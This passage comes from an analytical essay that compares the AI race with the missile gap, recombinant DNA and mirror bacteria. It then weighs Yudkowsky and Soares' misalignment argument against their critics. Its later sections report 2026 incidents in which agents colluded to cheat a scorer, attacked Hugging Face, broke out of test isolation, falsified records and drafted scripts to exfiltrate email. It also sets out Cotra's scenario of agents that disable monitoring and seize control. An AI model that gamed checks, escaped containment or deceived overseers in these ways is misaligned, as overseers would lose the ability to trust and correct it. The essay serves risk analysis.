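By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably in single figures, and the United States was ahead. Kennedy had already sped up missile production, and his government went on to order far more, with 1,000 Minuteman missiles eventually deployed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that a smaller arsenal would have been enough if the United States had known more about Soviet plans. The United States had been racing against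 a Soviet lead that did not exist, but the Soviet Union responded to the American build-up with its own and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

Both governments knew that the danger was nuclear war. But American leaders thought falling behind would make war more likely, so they saw the danger as a reason to build weapons.

Governments could misjudge a rival's AI even more easily. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. They write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many American politicians and executives describe a race as already under way. If they are right about China, the United States could again provoke the competition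 it fears. Companies know more about each other than the two governments did in 1958, because anyone can test a rival's released models, but they know much less about unreleased ones.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The biologists expected it to become a powerful research tool and, in time, to lead to new medicines. Some also feared that they might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after other scientists objected.

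In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. Several signers led the field, so they were asking their competitors to wait and promising to wait themselves. No law required anyone to comply, but no laboratory is known to have defied the request.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, including more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded. None of the feared harms appeared, and NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

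Commercial rivalry began after the moratorium had ended. Three teams raced to make bacteria produce insulin, a potentially lucrative medicine. In 1977 the team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work. A Harvard team had to take its experiments with human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners won in 1978 with a gene they had built chemically, which let them avoid the strictest rules. The rules were still in place when the race ended.

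### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one of them. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against trying in the journal *Science* and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages.

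Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their main defences. The viruses and microscopic predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread without limit. The group thought building one was at least a decade away.

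They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her project. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

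The request has no legal force. At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, researchers broadly agreed that nobody should build a mirror organism but disagreed about the steps leading up to one. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the part of a cell that makes proteins. It would be useful for producing mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

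### Why the biologists held back

Researchers gave up little by not making mirror bacteria, which explains their restraint fairly well. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living cell, so researchers gave up only one possible way of making them, years before anyone could have sold the result. A small sacrifice explains the DNA moratorium less well, because biologists expected so much from the technique. But the moratorium delayed their work by only some months, and because their competitors waited too, few of them fell behind.

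Scientists urged restraint in both cases before the danger was clear. In 1974 nobody had evidence that any particular experiment would cause disease, and the signers of Berg's letter wanted time to find out. The case against mirror bacteria is more specific, but it too rests on reasoning about an organism that does not exist.

Scientists could easily watch one another in both cases, which helped. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for recombinant DNA work in 1974. Most of them depended on public money, and their scientists built careers by publishing. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to keep the result secret, which removed most of the reason to do the experiment. AI companies, however, can earn money from a model without explaining how they trained it, or use one internally without telling anyone.

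Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The brief pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are exceptions.

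### How competition affects the quality of science

Scientific rivals don't always restrain themselves either. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how competition affects the quality of research in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the quality but gives a rival more chance to publish first. The scientist chooses the working time m that maximizes

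e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × expected share of the credit

where r is the discount rate, P is the promise of the project and Q(m) is its quality after time m. The team that publishes first gets the larger share of the credit. Because P multiplies everything else, it makes the project more valuable without changing the best choice of m. A scientist with no rivals would therefore take as long over an important protein as over an obscure one. Promise shortens the work only by attracting competitors. This separates the two incentives in the AI argument neatly, since here the reward brings people into the race and rivalry makes them hurry.

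Hill and Stein tested the model on 20,434 proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, using the first structure released for each. The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. It covers only ordinary university and company laboratories.

| | How they measured it | Difference for promising proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted the same protein when the first team's structure came out | About 10% were in such a race, rather than 6% |
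| Speed | Time from collecting X-ray data to submitting the structure | About two and a half months less, from a typical 1.8 years |
| Quality | An index of three technical measures | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

They measured promise by predicting how often other papers would cite the work in its first three years. The prediction used only facts that a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. This prediction is rough, explaining about 18 percent of the variation in citations. The measure of speed leaves out the time spent growing protein crystals.

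The quality index is more reliable because the archive calculates or checks its three components, so researchers can't inflate them. The components are the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fits data the researcher had set aside, and how many of the structure's parts bend at implausible angles. If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

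### Separating competition from difficulty

Important proteins might be harder to work out, which could explain the difference in quality. Large proteins usually are harder, but allowing for size reduced the difference by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein then looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams cared less about being first, and published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

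If promising proteins are harder, they should be harder for everyone. Quality did fall with promise in the structural-genomics groups, but much less steeply than in the other laboratories. Subtracting their decline from that of the other laboratories leaves an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations on quality and a little over four months on speed. Hill and Stein consider the quality figure conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition. The subtraction assumes that hidden difficulty affected both kinds of team equally, which is uncertain because the structural-genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins.

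A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that a rival was very likely to be working on it said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for those who read that this was unlikely. The first group also scored lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, but only by 3.4 percent. Researchers in most other fields surveyed answered similarly. The answers are statements of intent, and roughly nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

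Structural biologists hurried even though second place was worth having. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations. AI developers that lose first place also keep most of what they had, but the biologists' experience suggests that a race can still make people careless under those conditions.

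Other teams later redid many of the poor structures, and the best new versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Competition in structural biology was therefore wasteful, but others could correct the mistakes, which they could not do after a loss of control over AI.

### Whether most technologies are races

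In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that no country "won" electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates grew rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. He sees nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. He thinks falling two years behind in AI would be more like falling behind in stealth bombers, which leaves a country with slightly worse planes.

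Alexander thinks an AI race would matter only if, past some threshold, AI improved itself so quickly that a small lead became overwhelming. Otherwise, a delay would do a country little harm. But if AI did improve that quickly, nobody would have time to test the system between one level of capability and the next, and the winner would probably lose control of it, so alignment would matter more than finishing first. He therefore rejects the argument for racing in both cases, except when a group that has worked out how to align AI is competing with others that do not care about alignment.

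Some readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that a temporary lead can still matter. One wrote that the United States dominated car making from about 1900 to the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. In the second, the commenter said, the American army had trucks while the German army still relied on horses. Others answered that Germany was short of oil and factories, and that inventing a better car would not have solved either problem. The first commenter also argued that a large lead leaves room for safety work, as with early American nuclear technology. The missile gap is a difficulty for that view, because the United States was ahead in 1961 and kept building missiles.

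Alexander's argument is stronger for governments than for companies. Ford had reason to hurry even with no prospect of conquering the world, since many of its early competitors went out of business. A government persuaded by Alexander could stop worrying about coming second, while the companies under its laws kept racing for customers.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Grace claims more broadly that people regularly turn down or delay valuable technologies because of safety or ethical concerns. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

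Countries with very different cultures have often settled on similar limits without a treaty. Few have pursued genetic changes to human embryos, though such changes might make a country more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people tend to think.

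She also doubts that AI has to be an arms race. In one of her games, building AI at all carries a 50 percent chance of disaster, and each player does best by copying the other, as in the middle range of the two-developer example. She argues that the word "race" can lead people to assume an incentive that isn't in the payoffs.

Many of her examples involve regulators, though, and show little about what rivals do without them. A drug agency can stop every company in its country at once, so none loses customers to a competitor that ignores the rule. These cases support a common rule for AI more than voluntary pacing. Some of the other technologies may have been less profitable than they seem. Human cloning has never had many obvious customers, and nuclear power stations became expensive to build for several reasons besides safety.

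Grace quotes another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, who expected that attempts to regulate AI research would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Medical research does both, and governments regulate it heavily, so popularity alone doesn't protect a technology from regulation. But regulators set most of those rules before any company depended on doing what they prohibit.

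### How AI compares

AI differs from the four historical cases most clearly in how it makes money.

| | Profit along the way | Who competed | Where the danger begins | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | None; the government paid | The United States and, supposedly, Germany | Calculated, for ignition of the air | Pressed on |
| Missile gap | Contracts for manufacturers | Two governments | War, at an unknown point | Pressed on |
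| Recombinant DNA | Almost none before 1976 | A small number of laboratories | Unknown, but containable | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Mirror bacteria | None so far | A few research groups | Roughly, a cell that can reproduce | No mirror cell so far |
| Frontier AI | Billions of dollars from each generation | Several companies in at least two countries | Unknown | Short pauses in 2026 |

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the bomb project's plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It had no product to sell from the work, and its shareholders weren't expecting the work to bring growth, so only the government had to decide whether to stop. Berg and his colleagues called their moratorium two years before Genentech was founded. AI companies are trying to agree on limits when they already depend on revenue from new models, which puts them closer to the position of the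 insulin teams in 1977.

The number of competitors also makes restraint harder. Eleven scientists could speak for much of their field in 1974, but no such group could bind AI developers in the United States and China. Frontier AI training is easier to detect than work in a biology laboratory, because it needs very large data centres that are difficult to hide. An inspector could find the building but would need much better access to learn what the company was training there.

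Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war, and losing control of the technology. The first two are familiar from past arms races, but the third is new. The biologists at Asilomar came closest to facing a loss of control, since a bacterium can multiply after it escapes. They did not know at what point their experiments became dangerous, so they started with strict containment and relaxed it as experience showed that the organisms were safe. That method works only if early mistakes are noticeable and small enough to survive. Whether it would work for AI depends on whether a system too capable to control would first fail in smaller ways.

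## Whether more capable systems would escape control

Competition made structural biologists careless, but other teams could redo the poor work. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will not get a chance to redo their work, because they will cross an unknown threshold of capability before they solve alignment. A race alone does not make this true, so the claim needs separate evidence. Some emerged in the summer of 2026, when AI systems broke out of the environments where developers were testing them.

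### Behaviour and aims

MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, argues that customers want AI that can complete long, complicated tasks. A system can do this only if it keeps working towards an objective when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan whenever its opponent interferes but never stops playing to win. Stockfish has no feelings about chess. The argument relies only on the sense in which Stockfish has a goal, which is that its moves reliably lead to one result.

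If people switch off a system that is pursuing a goal in the real world, or retrain it to pursue a different one, it will not achieve the original goal. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. A capable enough system would therefore tend to resist being switched off or retrained, and to gather power, whatever its ultimate goal, unless its developers had given it goals that ruled this out.

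Training doesn't let developers choose an AI's goals directly, because it selects for outputs, and many different goals can lead to the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet food, sex and status, which used to lead to descendants and now often don't.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review of their book retells its story of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink ends up with that goal, and once it is powerful enough, it cages people and makes them chat. In other versions, it prefers artificial chat partners, or strings of nonsense that set off the same internal response, and does not need people. While Mink is an ordinary product, every version chats pleasantly with customers, and nobody can tell the versions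 apart.

### Why good behaviour may prove little

A weak system with the wrong goals might behave well because it is hiding them. MIRI compares testing such a system to watching a politician use power in a board game to find out whether he would abuse real power. The system might also behave well without any deceit. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Clara Collier's critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Asterisk Magazine, points out that a system too weak to take over gains nothing by planning to, so it may not form such plans until they become useful.

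A little probability shows what this does to a test. Suppose a tester thinks a new system is equally likely to have the intended goals or some others, and that a system with the intended goals always passes. Let f be the chance that a system with other goals passes too. After a pass,

chance that the goals are the intended ones = 1 / (1 + f)

If a tester is 50 percent confident that a system has the right goals, and a system with the right goals always passes the test, then the value of a pass depends on how often a system with the wrong goals would also pass. If it would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the tester's confidence to 91 percent. If it would pass 99 percent of the time, confidence rises only to 50.3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a thousand more tests of the same kind might add almost nothing. A new test helps only if it gives a system with the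 wrong goals a new reason to reveal them.

A weak AI system with the wrong goals would very likely still succeed commercially, because customers pay for useful work and it would do that work about as well as a system with the right goals. On this view, the revenue from each generation of systems shows that those systems were useful but provides almost no evidence about whether the next generation is safe.

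The final step is that a failure above the threshold can't be corrected. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares the situation to an asteroid spotted late. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they get only one attempt to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. MIRI adds that many alignment problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would first encounter them when a failure could no longer be corrected.

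Much of the disagreement with critics is about f. Yudkowsky and Soares think f is high and rises with capability. Their critics think that systems with the wrong goals usually show signs of it early enough for people to act.

### Whether the claim can be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions about today's systems that could turn out wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares can count an AI system's bad behavior as support for their theory and explain its good behavior by saying it might be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

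People can trust the colleague partly because they know a lot about human beings, very few of whom poison their co-workers. People disagree about whether similar confidence in a trained neural network is justified. Barnett and colleagues argue that it is, because training is much more precise than evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network. They think training is more like raising a child in a society where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, and where the child will almost certainly come to think so too.

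MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but says it also tends to settle on the first simple solution that works. Training could precisely control what a model does without controlling why the model does it. Similarly, a child might condemn moneylending sincerely or only to stay out of trouble, and the parents may not find out which until the child has money and nobody is watching.

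Barnett and colleagues also examine real cases cited by Yudkowsky and Soares, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. They object that such behavior is rare and reflects recognizably human faults, not alien goals. One reader replied that the goals don't have to be alien, since an ordinary selfish person who became superintelligent could be a disaster too.

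Some parts of the theory can be tested, however. It implies that systems trained to succeed will break rules to do so, and that they will behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues report that some current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and that frontier models can often recognize a test and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

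The criticism still has force, because Yudkowsky did not foresee that language models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly in ordinary use. It is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of a theory that did not change after such a surprise. Only an actual takeover could confirm the prediction that a stronger system would take over.

### Gradual progress and second chances

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI systems that are too weak to be dangerous and those that are too strong to stop. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which systems sometimes resist control and fail, and developers learn from the failures. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way, as the company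 released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

Kraus also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect such a clean break. He suggests they may be thinking of human evolution, since once our ancestors' brains had grown a few times larger, their abilities jumped far beyond those of chimpanzees. If AI doesn't make a similar jump, developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer.

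*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that slow progress helps but doesn't provide a second attempt. Developers would get practice on a related but easier problem, controlling weaker systems, and what they learned would still have to apply to later ones. The disaster story in IABIED deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost power, so the argument doesn't depend on a sudden explosion of intelligence.

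So speed matters less than two other conditions. Systems of middling capability have to fail in ways that people notice, and the remedies have to keep working as the systems improve. If both conditions hold, the risk can fall at each step quickly enough to keep the total low. If the first doesn't hold, nobody learns anything from the middle stage. If only the second is missing, the remedies appear to work for years until developers build a system on which they don't. Rendall and colleagues worry that such apparent success could make people complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led governments to act as if deterrence will never fail.

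### Kraus's three open questions

Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case that alignment is difficult on comparisons with space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch; nuclear reactors, where a reaction can accelerate faster than operators can respond; and computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for every gap. Kraus replies that comparisons can be chosen to support either side. AI training has engineers who can stop the process, check the results and change course, while evolution had none.

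He thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds this too strong, because a system might be able to produce useful ideas without being able or inclined to overthrow anyone. The question is becoming more urgent, since AI systems already lead a growing share of Anthropic's research. An AI-written proof is easy to trust if a computer can check it, but nobody has a similar way to check whether an alignment method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

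Kraus argues that a misaligned system would not necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power. The AI in the book's story gets past many obstacles that better precautions could have made harder to overcome. Companies could protect model weights more carefully, laboratories that handle dangerous germs could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more capable system writes and report anything suspicious. Other AI systems might also help humans. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would, since people who couldn't align one system probably couldn't align its rivals, and the systems might cooperate with one another instead.

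The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticizes the book but accepts this part of it. It compares people trying to outwit a superintelligence to a five-year-old trying to outwit a parent, because the child can't guess which clues will give a plan away. It also doubts that people would follow a perfect containment plan if they had one. As a rough measure of the mismatch, MIRI compares a superintelligence to a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and so get through about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would speed up much less, and Kraus thinks this would seriously slow any system that is only moderately superhuman.

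Kraus's last question is about how people respond to the AI in the book's story. The company barely tests a model that can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, no meaningful regulation exists, and investigators who find the AI's cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus thinks a real society would be more alert by then. The events of 2026 allow at least a partial check of his view.

### What customers pay for

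Supporters of gradual improvement can also argue that profit helps to solve the alignment problem as well as speeding up the race. A chatbot that insults people or ignores instructions loses customers, so a company that makes its models more controllable can sell more of them and spend the proceeds on further improvement.

The market rewards reliability that customers can see, so a company earns more by fixing a visible fault but nothing extra by spending a year looking for goals in its AI systems that no customer has noticed. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and said it had no solution yet. It disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations, and the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, said the company had given it too few resources. This is only one case, but the team was doing the kind of work that customers don't pay for directly.

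Customers also pay for persistence. A business that hires an AI agent for a week's work wants it to get around obstacles, not stop at the first one. MIRI notes that what looks like power-seeking in one setting counts as good hustle in another, so developers can't simply remove it. The Argument raises the possibility that AI companies could avoid the problem by building something like a much better ChatGPT, which would answer questions brilliantly but have no long-term goals. It observes, however, that they are working hard on agents instead, because businesses want AI employees.

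### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 this kind of persistence caused the most serious incident so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. Hundreds of agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

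*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research found. On 8 July one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and opened a channel for exchanging messages with other agents, though the agents were meant to be separate. About 1,200 of them eventually used it. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task in the test without doing the task.

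The agents kept going because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obviously obtained by cheating. This led them to spend several days working together to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some were looking for answers to particular tasks or for passwords.

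According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They also exposed a limited amount of private data, though OpenAI says they did not affect customer data or services. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity.

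### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators found little sign that the agents set out to deceive people, but more than 7 percent of the records they examined contained deliberate falsifications, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. All the falsifications that the investigators noticed were small, obvious trials. Agents also tried to rewrite records after the fact, though the investigators did not see them succeed. The agents were targeting the scorer, but people would have relied on the same records.

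The researcher Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that before the investigation she assumed a few agents had broken out separately to steal an answer key. She was wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated and their goal. She also had not expected them to hide evidence of their actions, or to abandon their own tasks to gather information for the others.

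Six months before the incident, the cheating that researchers knew about was on the scale of a single model editing a test so that it would pass. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She worries that future agents could set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, disable the monitoring meant to detect it, and recruit each new model. Meanwhile, the company would give them more and more of its work, and governments would come to depend on them too. She expects frontier agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

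"More than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. A hidden operation would have to survive for months while people looked for it. Readers of her essay doubted that agents would soon have any means of seizing physical power, and one suggested that "rogue" is the wrong word for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task. That description fits the investigators' findings well, but it is not very reassuring, because Yudkowsky and Soares have never claimed that a dangerous system would need any other motive.

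In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and OpenAI was arguably in that position for several days in July. But it moved to contain the agents once it noticed them, and nothing in the published findings suggests that it lost the ability to retrain or replace its models. The incident was a failure of containment, but not the lasting loss of control that the argument predicts.

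### Other breaches

Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the public internet during security tests and broke into real organizations. Models from Google and Meta were also involved in hacking incidents in 2026. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, distinguishes two kinds of failure in these disclosures. Some models exploited weaknesses to escape isolation. Others were told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. If a model attacks a real company because its instructions say the company is imaginary, the attack is evidence of careless testing more than of a misaligned goal.

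In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the first under a new reporting scheme. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one of them an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". In another case, disclosed on 18 November, an agent lost its record of earlier work and then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for the model to read. If so, training against one danger unintentionally produced another, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

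### Evidence that alignment is improving

Hundreds of millions of people, however, use AI models without any such incident, and developers' own assessments have been fairly calm. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. That rating covers only catastrophes, so it does not rule out a serious accident. It also applies only to one model as people were using it at the time, and Claude Opus 4 was much weaker than the models of July 2026. In addition, a developer that rates its own product has an interest in the result.

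Attempts to repair faults provide better evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic described a study in which AI researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This supports Barnett and colleagues, who expect developers to make progress by fixing one problem after another. But Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all ten results, because they worry about failures that nobody has found.

Researchers can test for that too. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. So f need not stay high if investigators can examine both. That model was not trying hard to avoid discovery, but a more capable one might try harder.

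GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed test results show that newer models are not always better aligned. If capability rises while alignment stays the same, the danger grows even though no test result gets worse.

### Present faults and a future threshold

Some of these findings would concern only security engineers, but others are relevant to whether a developer could reach a dangerous level of capability without knowing it.

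| Finding | Fault it reveals today | Bearing on an unmarked danger point |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured tests left models connected to the internet | Careless set-up | Very little |
| Agents broke out of isolation | Security too weak for the models inside | Some, because OpenAI misjudged what its models could do |
| Agents worked to disguise their cheating | Training that rewards the appearance of success | Considerable, because the same skill could hide faults from people |
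| Models can often recognize a test | Test results that may be too favourable | Considerable, because it raises f |
| Cheating grew from single models to 1,200 agents in about six months | Isolation designed for one agent at a time | Considerable, because the next change could be as fast |
| Training against prompt injection may have led to the email scripts | A remedy with side effects | Some, if remedies become less predictable as models improve |

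These findings give mixed evidence on how much warning developers would have if there were a point of no return, and none of them shows that one exists. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages and records, made false assumptions about the scorer and barely tried to hide from people. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of behavior from moderately capable systems, which would be strong enough to cause trouble but clumsy enough to get caught. They had also named cheating for reward as one of the more plausible risks from AI.

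But Cotra points out that the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. She isn't sure the next warning will be as clear. Developers may then have only a short period when systems can cause alarming accidents but can't yet conceal them.

### Whether anyone acted on the warnings

Alexander's review describes two strategies for this period. He and most people who work on AI safety would build up knowledge and institutions now, then take stronger action once the danger is clearer. MIRI wants a ban now because it does not expect a warning clear enough for that plan to work. The Argument complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without really arguing for it, that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs. The summer of 2026 was the first serious test of the plan to wait.

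The response to the attack counts against the book's picture of a society that sleepwalks into superintelligence. By 23 July, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some observers were calling the attack a warning shot, and OpenAI later used the same phrase. OpenAI let three outside investigators work in its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including their written reasoning. METR and Redwood took no payment. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training, and Amodei warned that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

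OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the July attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity on its own systems until 19 July, almost a week after the attack ended. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that the company ignored earlier warnings about agents escaping from tests and admitted internally to at least 80 cases in which agents had exceeded their limits. OpenAI disputes this account, points to the safeguards it has added, and objects that the suit singles it out for a problem the whole industry shares. No court has ruled on the allegations.

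The response dealt mainly with containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access despite the new precautions. MIRI wants governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical systems to shut down frontier projects quickly. This would also be useful in lesser accidents. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not create one.

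Developers also cannot safely assume that a fault has been cured because it has disappeared. If OpenAI trained its next model on examples from July and penalized visible cheating, the model might stop cheating or might get better at concealing it. MIRI warns that rejecting models with dangerous patterns of thought can hide those patterns. Developers would then lose the warning sign while the danger remained. An apparently successful repair could also restore a developer's confidence in its control, which would support Tan's doubt that accidents slow a race.

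Public alarm is not a reliable guide either. In November a series of computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, an airline and a bank. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. The book's story describes the reverse case, in which officials mistake an AI attack for the work of human hackers. Repeated false alarms could make people slower to believe a real one.

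Investigators would have to learn how the July behaviour arose in training to tell a real fix from a superficial one, and that was outside the scope of the first review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says such work would need. Outside researchers would run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, they would retrain a model without certain parts of the data and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

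## What experts and AI company employees believe

Nobody can study a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so researchers have surveyed experts about how likely one is. Some AI company employees have also spoken publicly about what they see at work. Their estimates range from 0.3 to 70 percent, partly because they are answering different questions.

### Competition compared with other risks

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a Delphi study, which is a survey in several anonymous rounds. After each round, the experts could see one another's answers and reasons and change their own.

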